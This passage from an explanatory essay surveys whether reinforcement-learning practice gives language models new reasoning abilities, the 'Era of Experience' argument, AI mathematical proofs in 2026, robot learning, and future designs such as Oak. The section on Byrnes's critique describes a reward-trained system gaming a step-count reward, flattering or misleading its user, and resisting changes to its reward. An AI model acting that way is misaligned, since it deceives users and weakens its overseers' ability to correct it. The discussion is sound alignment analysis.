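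Models that had practised did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a large original model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its practised version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

This can happen if practice narrows the range of approaches a model tries. Suppose the original model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Practice raises this to 90 per cent for six problems in ten but lowers it to zero for the rest, because the model no longer tries the approach they need. With one attempt per problem, the practised model solves 54 per cent of problems and the original solves 5 per cent. With 256 attempts, the original solves almost all of them, while the practised model solves only 60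 per cent.

A model allowed many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the competition DeepSeek used are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves. On one test, the original model answered 25 of these problems correctly and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The practised model also answered 25, with at least one sound solution to 23. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and concluded that practice does encourage correct reasoning.

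Yue and colleagues also found that a model could gain new ways of reasoning by training on a stronger model's written solutions, but in their experiments it did not gain them from its own practice.

### What practice needs to start from

It is hard to tell whether a model's ability is new when nobody knows everything the model was trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The models then practised on problems of various lengths. An answer counted only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

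Practice on problems of familiar length improved the models' first attempts but did not help them solve more problems within 128 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But after practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could solve only occasionally, models did solve more problems within 128 attempts, including problems with 15 to 20 operations that the original had almost never solved. Both sides of the dispute may therefore be right about different kinds of problem.

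The advantage formula helps explain why difficulty matters so much. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If its chance of solving the problem is one in 10,000, this falls to about 0.16 per cent. When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

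Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the original text was about a particular setting, such as a school rather than a zoo. When the setting was absent, or made up only 0.1 per cent of the text, practice didn't teach the models to solve problems in it. When simple two-operation examples from the setting made up 1 per cent, the models could learn through practice to solve problems with 20 operations.

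Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show more directly what practice draws on. They taught a small model to do arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of steps, such as "start with 7, add 3, then double it", which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards.

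One version of the model was trained only on solutions that worked forwards, another only on solutions that worked backwards, and a third on a mixture. All three then scored about 80 per cent on short problems. After practice on longer ones, the mixed version got at least 95 per cent right, compared with about 60 per cent for the forward version and 50 per cent for the backward one. Through practice, the mixed version had learned which method to use for which problem. The other two never learned the method missing from their examples, even though it would have earned them more reward.

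A few examples from a teacher can give a model a method it lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, allowing each up to 256 attempts per problem. Ordinary practice lowered the share of problems they solved by an average of 0.5 percentage points. In a second approach, each model went through three rounds of training. In each round it studied a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then practised. This raised the share solved by 9.8 points over the original models. Solutions to about 60 problems made practice far more productive because they gave the models some successes to reinforce.

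Practice sometimes teaches a model to combine skills in new ways. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model practised writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. Before this practice, it passed almost no tests that needed unfamiliar combinations of features, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Afterwards, it passed 60 to 70 per cent of them. It still failed on motion that differed more fundamentally from what it had practised, such as paths that repeat perfectly. Mathematical skills seem harder to combine. Models in *OMEGA* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) became good at separate skills but often could not use them together. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that practice produced complex new skills only in models that already had the simpler ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that a model also has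 to practise the combined task.

The models in these experiments were far smaller than the leading ones and had much less practice, so the results are weak evidence about the most that practice can achieve, though they are good evidence about how it works. Yue and colleagues suggested that more practice, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

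### An argument for learning mostly from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that practice will eventually matter much more than human records. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AI developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system.
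2. Imitating people can produce broad competence, but probably not abilities far beyond theirs.
3. A system that learns from its own actions produces new data, which get better as the system does.
4. To go beyond human knowledge, it needs rewards that depend on what its actions cause, not on whether an expert approves of them in advance.
5. Therefore, experience will become the main source of improvement.

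AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems, began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more while working with a program that checks proofs. Practice supplied about a thousand times as many proofs as people had.

An imitator can do better than the people it copies, so the second premise is too strong if it rules this out. Suppose 101 advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, so a model that learns to predict the majority's answer will do better than any single adviser. It can also combine facts that no single person knew all of, as the road worker could combine what she had heard about salt with what she knew about sugar.

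Neither method helps when everyone makes the same mistake. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained on what people thought 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events as the work of spirits. More writing from the same period would not correct it. People replaced such ideas by testing them against the world, and an AI unable to do this, they say, would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. This is the strongest part of their case, and it is consistent with the results from the chains of learners who only copied one another.

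Silver and Sutton's fourth premise is about who or what decides whether an action was good. An expert can read a cake recipe and predict that the cake will be tasty, or someone can bake the cake, eat it and say how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of judgment a grounded reward because it depends on what happened. An expert who only reads recipes may reject a strange one that would have worked. Grounded rewards can still come from people, such as the person who ate the cake.

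They don't treat experience and human data as opposites either. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes people. By the same reasoning, an AI could hear advice, act on it and learn from the results which advisers to trust. They argue against relying only on a fixed collection of human records.

Learning by trial and error is harder outside games and mathematics, however. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. One of them, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, said an AI could in principle learn by trial and error to control the magnets that guide protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but an error could send the protons into a wall and melt the pipe. The other, Kyle Cranmer, added that even harmless experiments take time and money. Silver agreed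 that the method suits situations where a system can learn from small mistakes to avoid big ones.

### What the rewards would teach a system to want

Someone also has to decide which consequences a system should be rewarded for. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user set a goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network would turn this goal into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would say from time to time whether she was satisfied, and the network would use her answers to adjust the reward. Silver and Sutton think this would let people correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm, although they accept that this isn't guaranteed.

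The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future AI may well work like this but strongly disagrees that its designers know how to make it follow people's wishes or care about their welfare. In the fitness example, a system rewarded for steps would do well if the user tied her step counter to a dog. Adding her satisfaction to the reward rules out that trick only if she notices it, and it gives the system a new reason to flatter or mislead her. A capable system might also learn that it gets more reward if nobody changes how it is rewarded, which would make gradual correction harder when it mattered most.

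In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that programmers have to write these reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. A language model has learned from human writing roughly what people mean by "help me get fit". A system that learns mainly from rewards would have less reason to act on that meaning if the code rewarded something else. A system can thus learn people's aims as well as facts from reports, and a design that relies less on reports has to supply those aims in some other way.

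A reader who replied to Byrnes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, was more hopeful. The reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because a system that cheats on its tasks won't become very capable. That seems plausible for programming, where developers soon find out if the code doesn't work. It is less reassuring where cheating is hard to detect, and solving reward hacking would show only that the system pursued its reward effectively, not that it had good aims.

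### Discoveries, and the proofs of 2026

In June 2026, Sutton claimed that generative AI can't make discoveries if it is trained by supervised learning, which teaches it to reproduce the answers in its training data. A Chinese report from the following month, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026), gives some of his reasons. In his view, language models are very good at imitating people but can't evaluate what they produce or really explore. AlphaGo, by contrast, found moves that no human had played and could evaluate them by their results.

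Discovery involves producing new ideas and finding out which are right. Text can help a great deal with the first part. A model trained on descriptions of two methods can propose combining them, even if nobody has done so before. But most new combinations fail, and learning to predict existing text gives a model no direct way to find out which ones work.

Mathematicians and AI companies tested this in late 2026. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model,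 Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Nobody had written these proofs down before, so language models can contribute to discoveries. But this doesn't refute Sutton's narrower claim about models trained only by supervised learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has largely driven recent progress in models that reason and write code, so the models behind the proofs very probably got a lot of this practice. The public accounts don't show how much each kind of training contributed. To find out, someone would have to give the same problems to a copy of the model trained on the same text without the practice.

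Proof checkers did some of the evaluation. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers also came with computer-checkable proofs (Xena Project, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of discovery because a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct. If a model proposed a treatment for death cap poisoning, somebody would have to try it to find out whether it worked.

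### Teaching robots to move

Robots provide a more direct test of know-how, because a robot that can describe a task perfectly may still fail to do it. In 2023, Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined what text and pictures from the web could add to a robot's training. To build their system, RT-2, they took a model trained on web text and images and trained it further on recordings of robots that people had steered through simple tasks. They wrote each movement as a string of numbers so that the model could produce movements the same way it produced words.

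In situations that the recordings did not cover, such as handling unfamiliar objects, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier system, RT-1. It could choose a rock when someone asked for an improvised hammer. RT-2 was also a much larger model, so its web training may not explain the whole improvement. More importantly, it learned no new movements from the web, as Ryle would probably have expected. It could only apply the movements in its robot recordings to new objects and instructions.

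Video contains much more information about movement than text does. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned to predict missing parts of a scene in a compressed form that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf. It then learned from about 62 hours of robot recordings how a robot arm's movements change the camera's view.

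To move a cup, this system predicted the results of various movements, made the one whose predicted result best matched a picture of the goal, then looked again and repeated the process. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, in laboratories that did not appear in its training data. Watching people and objects had replaced much of the robot's own experience, but the system still had to learn from the robot recordings what the robot's motors would do, because the video did not show this.

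Robots can become much more reliable by practising. In experiments published in 2025, Jianlan Luo and colleagues gave robot arms a few demonstrations of tasks such as fitting parts into a computer, then let them practise for rewards while a person stepped in to correct them. After one to two and a half hours, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, their success rate was about twice that of robots trained by imitation, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. Practice lets a robot find movements that are faster, or that recover better from a slip, than those a person demonstrates with the robot's arm.

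The company Physical Intelligence found something similar later that year with a larger model, which learned from demonstrations, corrections and then its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled how many tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failures. So far, the clearest successes in robotics have come from adding practice to human records rather than replacing them. Physical practice is also slow. DeepSeek's model could produce millions of answers, but a robot arm that takes 20 seconds per attempt can make only about 180 attempts an hour.

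### Three designs for future systems

Most leading developers first train systems on human records, then let them practise. This design has the most evidence behind it, including DeepSeek's scores, the mathematical proofs and the best robot results. Developers still have to find reliable rewards for work that no program can mark. Most of these systems also stop learning when training ends, so they can't draw lasting lessons from what happens when people use them.

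Sutton wants to start from experience instead. In July 2026, he and Khurram Javed left another AI company and founded Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they left because they wanted to take a slightly different path towards understanding intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* sets out what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any learner or simulation. A learner's picture of the world will therefore always be incomplete, and the learner has to keep updating it. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

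Sutton's method relies on temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects one prediction using a later one. A driver who expects a 30-minute journey might reach roadworks after 10 minutes and then expect to need another 28. She now has a better estimate for the whole journey, 38 minutes, and can move her original estimate towards it before she gets home. If she moves it a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 30.8 minutes.

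Many current systems store their experiences and learn from them in batches. Kris De Asis, who works with Sutton, compares this to a penguin whose wing is on fire but who goes fishing because its algorithm happened to pick out a memory of yesterday's enjoyable fishing. He and Sutton want systems to learn from each experience as it arrives and then discard it. 黄 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* that this approach has come close to the usual batch methods on some video games and simulated robot tasks. According to De Asis, it matched one widely used method with about 1/140 of the computation. He accepts that discarding everything is an extreme choice that suits their research, and that a practical system might keep some experience for later training.

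The full design, called Oak, is more ambitious. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes a system that creates its own concepts and skills in five steps. A household robot might, for example, start to notice whether a door is open, set itself the task of opening it, learn how to do it, learn what usually follows, and use what it has learned in its plans. All parts of the system would keep learning. But *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a set of notes on one of his talks, lists two problems without a reliable solution. The first is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn new things, though Sutton now says this is "totally curable". The second is that nobody has a good general method for creating useful concepts from scratch.

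Oak Lab's long-term goal is a system with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The published results on games and simulated robots are far from that goal. They also don't test whether a system could learn nearly as wide a range of knowledge from its own experience as language models get from text. Silver has also founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which 钟 describes as a bet on a similar approach. His earlier systems showed that experience alone can be enough in games with exact rules, but extending this to the open world is still a plan.

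Yann LeCun, who doubted that language could give a machine common sense, is pursuing a third design at his company, AMI Labs. He wants systems to learn how the world works mainly by predicting what happens in video and other sensory data, and then to plan by predicting the results of their own actions. V-JEPA 2, an early version of this idea from his former employer, showed that learning from video can greatly reduce the robot experience a system needs for simple tasks. Planning over hours instead of seconds, and using the same world model for many kinds of work, would go well beyond what it demonstrated.
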